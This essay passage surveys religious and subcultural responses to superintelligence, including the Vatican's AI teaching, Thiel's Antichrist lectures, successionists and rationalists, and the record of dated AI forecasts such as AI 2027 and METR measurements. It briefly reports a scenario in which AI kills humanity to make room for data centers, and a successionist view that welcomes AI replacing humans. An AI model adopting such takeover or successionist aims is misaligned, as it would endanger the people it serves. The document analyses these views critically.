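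In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) reproduces Coxon's statement, which accuses both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in the press but express them in private. The statement calls the company irresponsible, so it is hard to believe that it was a publicity stunt, as some readers suspected. However, the claim about private conversations is one person's report. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls.

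Many worried employees have stayed. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some considered the problem fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff have also signed public letters asking governments to slow AI development. Axios did not give a number, but unlike outside critics, these employees have seen the unreleased models.

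People who build AI and people who quit often agree about the danger but disagree about how their own work affects it. According to *Two Anthropics*, Anthropic's founding argument was that powerful AI was coming anyway, so careful companies should be at the front. If an engineer thinks the chance of catastrophe is 12 percent if careless companies lead and 10 percent if a careful one does, she should help the careful one. If she comes to think that the careful company's presence speeds up the race and raises the chance to 14 percent, she should leave. Nobody can measure differences that small, so colleagues with the same fears can reach opposite decisions, and a high salary makes it easier to decide to stay.

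Resignations also change the average belief among a company's staff. If the most frightened people leave, the company has fewer employees who would refuse to release a dangerous model, and the next person who objects has fewer colleagues to agree with them.

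## Christian teaching on superintelligence and Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures

Christians can answer AI researchers' jokes about building God with the Bible's many warnings against man-made gods. The Catholic Church has developed that answer into formal teaching since 2025, and evangelicals, who have no central authority, have issued their own statements. The investor Peter Thiel reads the same scriptures as a warning against the people who want to restrain AI.

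### The Vatican on intelligence and idols

In January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI approved by Pope Francis. It begins with an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". AI researchers usually call a machine intelligent if it produces the responses an intelligent person would. The Catholic account follows Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished reason, which works through a problem step by step, from intellect, which grasps a truth directly. Both belong to a whole person, who has a body, lives among other people and seeks God. On this view, a machine can imitate some products of human thought without thinking.

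A footnote adds that even an AGI that appeared truly intelligent would "remain functional in nature". No test result could therefore count against the doctrine, so the Church avoids the embarrassment of critics who said that computers would never play good chess. But the doctrine also can't be used to predict what a machine will be able to do. A system could outwit every general on Earth without understanding anything in Aquinas's sense. Elsewhere the Vatican makes a claim that future machines could overturn when it writes that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment.

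The note says the danger to humanity's survival "demands serious attention", but calls misuse by malicious people more immediate and pressing. This ranking is a judgment about technology, a subject in which theologians have no special expertise.

The Vatican says that as societies lose their connection with God, some people turn to AI for meaning. It considers putting something people have made in God's place idolatry, and warns that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or seem to. Because AI comes from human minds and human data, the Vatican argues, people who worship it are really worshipping humanity and becoming slaves to their own work. The charge of idolatry fits Anthony Levandowski, who proposed worshipping AI, and perhaps the Spiralists who take a chatbot's replies as revelation, but not an engineer who merely expects AI to cure cancer.

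The note cites Revelation 13:15 for its point about speech. In that verse, a second beast gives life to a statue of the first so that it can talk, and people who refuse to worship it die. Many Christians identify the first beast with the Antichrist, so the Vatican had connected talking machines with the Antichrist, though only in a cross-reference, eight months before Thiel's lectures in San Francisco.

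The note also rejects transhumanism for treating the body as an obstacle, which the Mormon and Christian Transhumanist Associations would dispute. It repeats Francis's call for a ban on weapons that kill without human control. Otherwise it asks everyone from families to international organizations to act at their own level, under the principle of subsidiarity, which holds that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves.

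### Pope Leo XIV's encyclical

Francis died in April 2025, and his successor, Leo XIV, took up the subject at once. A guest recalled in an interview for Lawfare (2026) that two days after his election that May, Leo told the cardinals he had named himself after Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* ("of new things") dealt with the rights of industrial workers. He saw AI as the new thing of his own time. In June he told a conference in Rome that access to data must not be confused with intelligence, but in November he wrote that technological innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation.

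On May 25, 2026, Leo published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. An encyclical is a formal papal teaching letter and carries more authority than the 2025 note. Leo called for robust regulation of AI and asked developers to work for the common good rather than profit (PBS News, *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*, 2026). *Is Magnifica Humanitas aimed at Peter Thiel's techno-political empire?* (Colsy, 2026) describes the encyclical's central contrast between the builders of Babel, who wanted a tower that reached heaven, and Nehemiah, who organized the people of Jerusalem to repair their city wall. Nehemiah had families each take a section, which is close to subsidiarity.

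The writer Nathan Schneider argues in *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses* (2026) that a central aim of the encyclical is to counter the secular apocalypses that have spread in AI culture. If he is right, Leo disagrees with Kurzweil and Yudkowsky for a similar reason. Both expect one invention to settle humanity's fate, which leaves little role for the slow work of law and conscience. However, *Rerum Novarum* came more than a century after the first steam-powered factories, and the Church has less time than that to respond to AI if Yudkowsky's timetable is even roughly correct.

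### Evangelicals: a tool for mission or a rival god

Evangelical statements are not binding, and their authority depends on who signs them. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles on AI signed by dozens of evangelical leaders. The signers accepted that AI may far surpass many human abilities but denied that it could ever have the dignity of human beings, who alone bear God's image. They also denied that it would produce a perfect world. They said they did not fear the future, because they believed that nothing people create can defeat God's plan.

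Even if a believer takes that last claim to mean that AI cannot wipe out humanity, it does not rule out a disaster that kills many millions of people. Christians who trust in God's plan still take precautions, such as wearing seat belts. In its 2023 resolution, the denomination asked governments and companies to develop AI with the utmost care. In May 2025 the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez went further in an open letter to President Trump. They welcomed powerful tools that cure diseases but opposed autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control.

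Other evangelicals mostly see AI as an opportunity. Bible translators use language models to draft translations for languages that have no Bible. Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, now works at Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. He told the *Guardian* in 2025 that his life's mission was to work on technology that would improve everyone's life and hasten Christ's return. By contrast, the Oxford mathematician John Lennox sees the technology as a rival god. In his book *2084*, he compares the hope of upgrading humans into gods to the Antichrist's claim to be God, and discusses the speaking statue of Revelation 13.

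These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lennox's fears are not about translating the Gospel of Mark. The disagreement is about superintelligence itself. If it is only a better tool, missionaries should want it soon, but if people will inevitably treat it as an authority on how to live, building it creates the temptation, whatever its makers intend.

### Meetings between churches and AI companies

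Church leaders and Silicon Valley executives have been talking for nearly a decade in the "Minerva Dialogues", with participants from Google and LinkedIn, according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB) report *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). The most concrete result of the Vatican's contacts with companies is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft and IBM signed with the Pontifical Academy for Life in February 2020. It commits signatories to principles such as transparency and impartiality. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in January 2023, and Buddhists and leaders of other Asian religions followed in Hiroshima in July 2024.

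The Rome Call is the closest thing to a shared religious text on AI, but it covers the fairness and reliability of algorithms and has no doctrine about superintelligence. It is voluntary, and no inspector checks whether Microsoft, one of its signatories, complies.

Anthropic's co-founder Christopher Olah spoke at the presentation of Leo's encyclical. Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish report in *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical* that he acknowledged companies like his need moral direction. Companies rarely help launch documents that call for regulating them. But Anthropic already favored some regulation, and sharing a stage with the pope is good publicity, so Olah's appearance had little downside for the company.

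### The Antichrist and the force that restrains him

Thiel's argument relies on two terms from the New Testament. The first, "antichrist", appears only in the letters of John, which warn of one who is coming and of many who have already come. Early Christian writers combined him with other figures, including a tyrant in the Book of Daniel, the beast of Revelation and the "man of lawlessness" in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians. The combined figure is a final ruler of the whole world who deceives people into worshipping him before Christ returns.

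The same letter by Paul mentions a *katechon*, Greek for "that which restrains", which holds the lawless one back until his time comes. A theologian points out in an essay for USC Dornsife that Paul never says what it is. The Greek describes it once as a thing and once as a person. Many early Christians thought it was the Roman Empire. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party, thought Christians could and must identify it in history, according to UnHerd. Christians have always had mixed feelings about the *katechon*, because whatever delays the Antichrist also delays the return of Christ, which Gelsinger hopes to hasten.

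Thiel was raised evangelical and calls his religious views somewhat heterodox. He learned about Schmitt roughly thirty years ago from the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver, according to *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*, a *Wired* article reposted by Reader Supported News. He gave private lectures on the Antichrist at several universities before giving four in San Francisco in September and October 2025. The ACTS 17 Collective, which promotes Christianity among technology workers, hosted the San Francisco lectures. Tickets cost $200 and phones were forbidden, Michaelson writes in *Peter Thiel’s Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, but recordings leaked.

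### Thiel's argument

Older stories about the Antichrist have a gap in the plot, Thiel told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025. They don't explain how one man could take over the world, except by hypnotic speeches. Thiel fills the gap with fear of catastrophe. From that interview, the lectures and his essays, his argument runs as follows:

1. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, climate change and AI could each cause a global disaster.
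2. Frightened people will want protection, and the "default political solution" is "one-world governance", as quoted by his friend and colleague Joe Lonsdale (Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*).
3. A government able to stop dangerous research everywhere would have to watch and control everyone, and nobody could escape it.
4. Such a state would be a disaster in its own right. He called it a "bad singularity", according to d'Ancona, in *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*.
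5. The Bible foretells a final world ruler, who will come to power promising "peace and safety".
6. So people who use the fear of catastrophe to argue for global control are preparing the way for the Antichrist, whether they know it or not.

In a 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, Thiel treated "Antichrist or Armageddon" as a religious version of an older secular choice, "one world or none." That phrase comes from a 1946 film that, according to Seen & Unseen, argued that nations must unite or perish in atomic war. Thiel wants to avoid both the Antichrist and Armageddon, so he doesn't deny that AI is dangerous.

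Thiel's language about individuals is less balanced. In the San Francisco lectures, as quoted by Reason (2025), he said that today "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and called Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires". The Luddite label fits Bostrom and Yudkowsky badly. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and Yudkowsky wants to halt advanced AI so that people survive to enjoy other technologies. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* notes that Thiel once funded Yudkowsky.

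### Can fear of AI lead to world government?

The first four steps don't depend on scripture, and they contain a serious argument. Others linked catastrophic risk to world government before Thiel did. The economist Bryan Caplan made a secular version of the argument in 2008, warning that fear of other disasters could lead people to accept a permanent world tyranny. Bostrom himself argued in 2019 that if technology made it easy for anyone to destroy civilization, only extremely effective policing and global governance could prevent that destruction. His claim was conditional, and he worried that such powers could be abused.

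The argument is weakest where it moves from international rules to a single government. Eighty years after *One World or None*, nine countries have nuclear weapons, inspectors visit reactors under a treaty, and no world state exists. Limits on AI might need closer inspection because chips are easier to hide than reactors, but inspectors could count chips in data centers without having power over schools or newspapers.

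Even someone who fears tyranny as much as extinction has to compare the two probabilities. Suppose AI without a treaty has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and a treaty would cut this to 4 percent but add a 3 percent chance of permanent tyranny. The treaty would lower the total risk from 10 to 7 percent. If it added an 8 percent chance of tyranny, the total would rise to 12 percent and Thiel would be right to oppose it. Thiel shows that the risk of tyranny belongs in the calculation, but he doesn't show that it would exceed the reduction in extinction risk.

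Thiel has also argued almost the reverse. At the Aspen Ideas Festival on June 30, 2026, he said that Leo's encyclical might influence American policymakers but not Chinese leaders, so the pope was in effect "working for the Chinese Communists". The audience laughed, according to the National Catholic Reporter. If China will ignore any limits, a world government that enforces them is unlikely. Thiel could answer that one-sided limits come first and their failure then creates pressure for global ones, but the danger would then be more distant than words like "legionnaires" suggest.

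### Replies from theologians

The scriptural steps in Thiel's argument are weaker. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, a 2025 essay in the American religious journal *First Things*, Thiel and Sam Wolfe write that Paul gives "Peace and safety!" as the words that herald the Antichrist. The verse, 1 Thessalonians 5:3, doesn't mention the Antichrist. Paul writes that people will be saying this when the day of the Lord surprises them. The phrase therefore describes complacency, whereas AI safety campaigners are trying to alarm people.

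The traditional Antichrist is also nearly impossible to recognize, because he appears to be good. Thiel and Wolfe quote the early Christian writer Hippolytus, who warned that he would appear as a lamb but be a wolf within. If kindness and a wish for peace can be signs of the Antichrist, almost any reformer fits. The essay lists earlier suspects, including Nero, Muhammad, several popes, Napoleon and Franklin Roosevelt. The world outlasted all of them, so past attempts to identify the Antichrist have a poor record.

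Thiel says the Antichrist interests him mostly because nobody else is talking about it, and that earlier Christians would have seen this silence as a sign that the Antichrist was near. In *Corrupting the Katechon* (2026), the theologian Douglas Farrow calls the premise untrue. The scholar of religion Brad Onishi grew up hearing from evangelicals that communism would produce the Antichrist and a one-world government by brokering peace. He told Gazetteer SF that Thiel's version was common throughout the Cold War. The idea's age doesn't make it wrong, but it does undermine the claim that everyone has forgotten it.

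Catholics objected more strongly when Thiel took the lectures to Rome. He began a private four-day series near the Vatican on March 15, 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and the Catholic universities first associated with it denied any official involvement. *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026) reports that Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised Popes Francis and Leo on AI, accused Thiel of "theological regime change".

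In July, Thiel and Wolfe replied in a second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things. The essay draws on Pope Benedict XVI to argue against the Swiss theologian Hans Küng, who hoped that the world's religions could agree on a common ethic as a basis for peace. According to the National Catholic Reporter, Thiel presents both Küng and Pope Francis as potential Antichrist figures. The church historian Massimo Faggioli told the newspaper that the essay was extreme and that Thiel "truly believes that we are in the end times".

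Part of the case against Küng rests on a joke Ratzinger made in a 1988 lecture in New York. According to an extract in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), he told the audience that the Antichrist in a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov had a theology doctorate from Tübingen, where Küng taught. But Ratzinger had taught there too, and his lecture was about how scholars interpret the Bible, not global regulation. He wrote about global regulation later, as pope, in the 2009 encyclical *Caritas in Veritate*. It called for a "true world political authority", limited by law and subsidiarity, to deal with problems such as disarmament and the environment. This proposal from Thiel's favorite pope was much closer to world government than Leo's call to regulate AI.

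Solovyov's 1900 story also gives Thiel little support. Its Antichrist is a humanitarian who unites the world and offers each branch of Christianity what it most wants. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) retells the ending, in which an Orthodox elder exposes the Antichrist by asking what he himself believes about Christ, and he cannot answer. The elder is testing religious belief, so a person's views on AI treaties or regulation would not affect whether they passed.

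The official *Catechism of the Catholic Church* describes the Antichrist's deception differently from Thiel, as a "pseudo-messianism" in which humanity glorifies itself in place of God. It says that traces of this deception appear wherever people claim to fulfill within history a hope that only God can fulfill beyond it. That could apply to a world government that promised perfect peace, but it applies at least as well to Kurzweil's promise that machines will end death and bring back the dead.

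### The objection that Thiel invests in AI

Thiel was an early backer of many AI companies and co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies, police forces and spy agencies. Lichtenberg argues that Thiel's Antichrist is a composite of everyone who would constrain his investments, and that the theory shuts down debate because nobody can negotiate in good faith with the Antichrist's servants. Critics quoted by the National Catholic Reporter make similar complaints about Thiel's politics. In 2022, Thiel gave $15 million to a group supporting the Senate campaign of JD Vance, now vice president. Thiel said in a leaked lecture that he had urged Vance to ignore the pope on moral questions and simply pray for him, according to Letters from Leo's *JD Vance’s Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist*.

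Thiel's financial interest in his argument doesn't make it wrong. His interest in Schmitt seems to predate Palantir, founded in 2003, and all of his AI investments, so he probably didn't invent the theology to protect them. Money may still have influenced which conclusions he drew from it.

The best evidence of this is that Thiel applies his suspicion unevenly. When Douthat suggested to him that the Antichrist might use Palantir's surveillance technology, Thiel answered that this was obviously not what he thought he was doing. But a world state that controlled everyone would need software for tracking people far more than it would need an activist like Greta Thunberg, and none of the people Thiel calls legionnaires of the Antichrist sells such software.

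His first essay in *First Things* had allowed for this danger. Thiel and Wolfe read Francis Bacon's 1626 story *New Atlantis* as a coded account of the Antichrist's rise. In the story, a secretive research institute on a remote island has almost unlimited power over nature, sends spies to collect other countries' discoveries, and decides which of its own inventions to reveal. They conclude that the Antichrist already runs the island and will use its submarines and aircraft to conquer the world. In their account, he gains power by controlling the most advanced technology, and nobody on the island is trying to regulate it.

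## How members join and stay, and what happens to dated predictions

The groups described so far differ widely as organizations, but most expect machines to surpass people soon. The table compares eight of them. Each row describes a typical committed participant, so it leaves out much of the variety within each group.

| Group | Founder | Route of entry | Cost | Ritual | Boundary with outsiders | Expected end | Member's duty |
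|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way of the Future | Anthony Levandowski | Unclear | A small planned fee | None confirmed | None visible | A godlike AI takes charge | Worship it |
| Mormon Transhumanist Association | Lincoln Cannon and others | Mormon upbringing, friends | Low | Monthly meetings | Open | Resurrection and godhood | Use technology toward both |
| Rationalists | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Essays, fiction, student clubs | From nothing to a whole career | Winter solstice concert | Open forums, heavy jargon | AI kills everyone unless people act | Prevent it |
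| Zizians | Ziz LaSota (disputed) | Her blog, then personal contact | Home, sleep, outside friends | Sleep experiments | Hostile | A superintelligence with the wrong values | Never yield |
| Successionists | None | Essays, podcasts, talks | None | None | Some private meetings | AI inherits the future | Build a successor, or don't resist |
| Spiralists | None | A chatbot | Mostly time | Swapping seeds and spores | Open forums | A new era shared with AIs | Spread the texts |
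| AI company staff | Company founders | A job application | Working life, for high pay | Occasional chants | Trade secrecy | Abundance or catastrophe | Build it before others do |
| Thiel's lecture audience | Peter Thiel | Ticket or invitation | $200 in San Francisco | None | No phones | Antichrist or Armageddon | Resist world government |

How much a group demands has little to do with how extreme its doctrine is. Successionists, for example, contemplate the end of humanity but ask almost nothing of one another. Groups whose members live or work together demand the most. Mercer and Trothen note that many of the newer groups are fluid, have no fixed location and don't necessarily center on a charismatic figure. That describes Spiralism and successionism well, but half of the groups in the table are hard to imagine without one particular person.

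### Joining through friends, books and chatbots

Later research mainly supported two of Lofland and Stark's seven conditions for conversion: bonds with members and intensive interaction. These two conditions also fit the AI groups best. Leverage Research's recruits and LaSota's circle lived among fellow members. A doubtful new employee at an AI company also works among colleagues who expect superintelligence. But people who already expect it are more likely to apply, so nobody knows how many employees the job converts.

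The other conditions fit less well. In the model, a person is under strain before meeting the group, but belief in AI catastrophe can itself create the strain, as Roko's basilisk did for some readers. Lofland and Stark also thought that converts needed a religious way of solving problems, whereas most LessWrong users are atheists who treat superintelligence as an engineering problem. The condition that a person be at a turning point explains very little, because almost anyone who has just finished college and moved to San Francisco meets it.

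People who convert through reading alone are a bigger problem for the model. Many rationalists first found the community through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, without knowing any members. A defender of the model can point to its distinction between people who profess a belief and people who work for it. Someone can read a book about AI catastrophe, agree with it and carry on as before. Those who change careers often do so after meeting other believers in a student club, a fellowship or a shared house. But argument can evidently sometimes move people to act without those friendships. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, after a career spent outside the rationalist community.

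Spiralists seem to fit the model only partly. A chatbot persona offers constant attention and rarely objects to anything, but the belief has a different source. In the Unification Church, a recruit gradually accepted opinions that her friends already held. A persona has no settled opinions before the conversation starts, and the user often supplies the first spiritual idea, so she is partly converting to a more elaborate version of her own thoughts.

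### Why people stay

The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1994 that strict churches are strong because heavy demands drive away people who would enjoy the benefits without contributing. The people who remain are more committed, which makes the group more rewarding for everyone in it.

Evidence from the AI groups supports this only in part. The Mormon Transhumanist Association asks very little of its members and loses few of them, but people with so few obligations have little reason to resign. At Leverage, someone who left could lose a job, a home and a partner in the same week. This kept people in whether or not they still believed, so a low dropout rate there would also have been poor evidence of conviction. Employees of AI companies face milder pressure to stay, since leaving early can mean giving up shares.

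The looser groups have no formal membership, so a successionist who changes his mind just stops listening to the podcasts. Nobody records these departures, so researchers can't calculate how many believers the movements keep.

### One forecast and several duties

In November 2026 the AI evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this as a sign that time was running out and wrote that "we could stop the labs." Anthropic drew a different conclusion from similar information and went ahead with its stock market listing. It had told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

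Each group adds its own premises to the forecast. Rationalists think that a superintelligence will have the wrong goals unless someone solves a hard technical problem first, and that people can still prevent it from being built. Effective accelerationists value intelligence wherever it occurs, so they want to hasten the arrival of superintelligence. Kurzweil's followers may want to hasten it because everyone who dies before the singularity misses the chance to live forever. Terasem's members expect a good outcome and prepare to be part of it by recording their lives. Levandowski thought that nobody could stop a superintelligence but that worship might influence how it treated people. Thiel accepts that AI is dangerous but is more afraid of the government that might restrain it.

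These differences would remain even if everyone agreed on the odds. Suppose that building superintelligence has a probability *p* of causing human extinction and otherwise brings a benefit *B*, and that extinction is a loss *L*. If the only alternative is never to build it, building is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, or *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

Someone who thinks human extinction would be ten times as bad as success would be good should accept at most a one in eleven risk of extinction, or about 9 percent. A successionist who thinks AIs would use the universe as well as humans would sees almost no loss in human extinction, and so should build AGI at almost any risk. The company researchers who told Jasmine Sun that the risk was around 10 percent put it slightly above the 9 percent limit. They can still justify their work if they value the benefits more highly or think someone else will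 build AGI anyway.

The attitudes also differ in what evidence could change them. If engineers learned to give AI goals reliably, most rationalists would have much less reason to object. No discovery about danger to humans would change the mind of a successionist who doesn't care whether humans survive.

### Festinger's study and its critics

People who expect a prophetic movement to survive failed predictions usually have in mind a study by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists joined her group with several paid observers, posing as believers. They predicted that people who were deeply committed to a belief, and had other believers to support them, would keep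 it after events disproved it and would try harder to convert others.

Their book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), reported this. After the saucers failed to arrive, Martin received a message that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had turned reporters away now contacted the newspapers. In 1957, Festinger used the case in his general theory of cognitive dissonance.

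Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, argues that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. Kelly worked partly from Festinger's papers, which, according to Bunk, became available in early 2025. They show that the group had been seeking converts for months before the predicted date. Martin's main followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, had published her messages in a magazine and planned a book. In one session, members pressed five visiting teenagers to accept that they were among the 144,000 people who would be saved. The published book treats an hour of instruction given to a cemetery salesman in early December as minimal outreach, but uses a similar lecture to an Air Force sergeant on December 18 to illustrate intense recruiting.

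The researchers also shaped what they observed. The group believed Riecken had high spiritual rank and called him "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. When he came back and said his doubts were gone, Martin brightened and began writing the message about the canceled flood. Another observer, Liz Williams, invented a prophetic dream and faked messages from aliens. Martin took the mysterious arrival of such newcomers as independent confirmation.

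Martin's group soon broke up. In 1955 she told a magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Her later followers filled 24 volumes with her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy. Kelly adds that later studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses mostly found that failed prophecies reduced conviction or recruitment.

Kelly's evidence badly damages the book, but his conclusion is somewhat too strong. Charles Laughead suggested afterwards that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly counts this as backtracking, but turning a failed physical rescue into a spiritual one is also a way of saving a belief, as Festinger would have predicted. The Jehovah's Witnesses recruited more slowly after failed dates but still have millions of members. According to a news article quoted in the blog post *Did Leon Festinger commit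 some sort of research fraud?* (2025), there were many ethical breaches, but not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the study. Laboratory experiments also support the theory of cognitive dissonance, so Kulveit can still use it to explain successionism.

A missed date need not make believers in AI groups more fervent, and many may just lose interest. Kelly points out that researchers find surviving movements more easily than extinct ones, so the published cases probably exaggerate how often movements recover.

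### The record of dated forecasts

| Author and year | Forecast or target | By December 2026 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec, 1978 | Hardware equal to a brain for $1 million by 1988 | Wrong | Set later dates |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Still open | None known before his death in 2024 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1999 | A self-improving AI by 2010, preferably 2005 | Missed | Dropped the plan and now avoids exact dates |
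| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | Computers match the brain's processing power by 2019, with no clear line between people and computers | Roughly right about the largest computers, wrong about the line | Kept 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI | Still open | Moved later, then earlier again |

Vinge allowed for a wide range of dates, but Crockford reports that he thought superhuman intelligence would most likely arrive within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. Kurzweil's hardware forecasts follow a measured trend, unlike his forecasts about how people would live. He has also kept his main dates for so long that new evidence seems to have had little effect on them.

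Yudkowsky made one later prediction with a date, in a 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. The bet is weak evidence of his beliefs, because even someone sure that the world would survive could treat it as a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate research and then surpass people. It has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. In the race ending, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centers, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

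The revision behind that headline was smaller than it looked. The forecasters' most likely year was 2027, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50 percent chance, were later. Suppose the chance that AGI arrives is 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030. The most likely year is 2027, but the total does not pass 50 percent until 2030. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old most likely year with a newer figure of a different kind. The criticism is fair, but readers are likely to remember a year that appears in a title. *Introducing AI 2027*, written for the launch, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

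AI Futures Project also lists Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of AGI, which was about 2070 in 2018, 2027 from the end of 2022 until January 2025, and December 2030 a year later. During that last year the date receded faster than time passed, much like the date of a failing prophecy. But in April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

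The group has also graded its own predictions in public. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August the group's estimate was 70 to 90 percent, and the group admitted that China had not centralized its AI projects as the scenario described. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, and they called for a pause. Their estimates of the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent, depending on the forecaster.

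These forecasters publish their errors and have moved their predicted dates both earlier and later, which few prophets do. They have also changed the milestone they forecast, from a superhuman coder to an automated coder to a superhuman researcher. They define each milestone, but the changes make it harder for outsiders to tell whether an old forecast failed.

### Forecasts about a measurable technology

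AI forecasters can measure partial progress, so they can tell long before the predicted end whether a forecast is too optimistic, too pessimistic or about right. Martin's followers had no such measure, because the flood would either happen or not. Some of the AI forecasts have come true early. In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did so in late 2022. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, admitted in 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on two standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

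In the group's August 2026 calculation for the automated coder, for example, Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast as they would be without it, that the gain over their unaided speed doubled every 5 months, and that full automation would correspond to 20 times their unaided speed. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast at the start, it would be May 2029.

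That starting number is very uncertain. AI Futures Project cites two estimates of the speedup: 1.04 to 1.2 times from a METR study, which METR thought was too low, and 4 times from a survey of Anthropic employees. Kokotajlo took some confidence from three methods giving similar dates, but the group acknowledged that its members might unconsciously have chosen numbers that fit their existing views.

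METR's direct tests are less subjective. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. This length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. These are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none of the evaluations AI designed for METR's staff were useful to them, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

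METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders have to trust the few people who saw it. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a speedup had been below 4 percent even in their fastest model, so either progress changed very suddenly or METR's figure is too high.

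Those people also belong to a small circle. Nikola Jurkovic, who told nontechnical rationalists to drop projects without quick results, helped produce METR's November measurements. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote about the Anthropic assessment, works at METR and thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Several alarmed articles about one METR report shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence, although shared employers and friends don't make the measurements wrong.

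### What fast progress is evidence for

A 27-hour task is evidence of what AI can do, and a steady trend is weaker evidence that superintelligence will come soon. Neither is evidence of what superintelligence would do to people. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Faggella all expected machines to become extremely capable but disagreed about what would follow, so rapid progress can't show which of them is right.

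Suppose someone gives a 40 percent chance to slow progress and 20 percent to each of three outcomes of fast progress: salvation, extinction, and human survival without control. She then sees results that are three times as likely if progress is fast. Her estimate for slow progress should fall to 18 percent and each of the other three should rise to 27 percent, so the results give her as much new reason to hope for salvation as to take extinction seriously.

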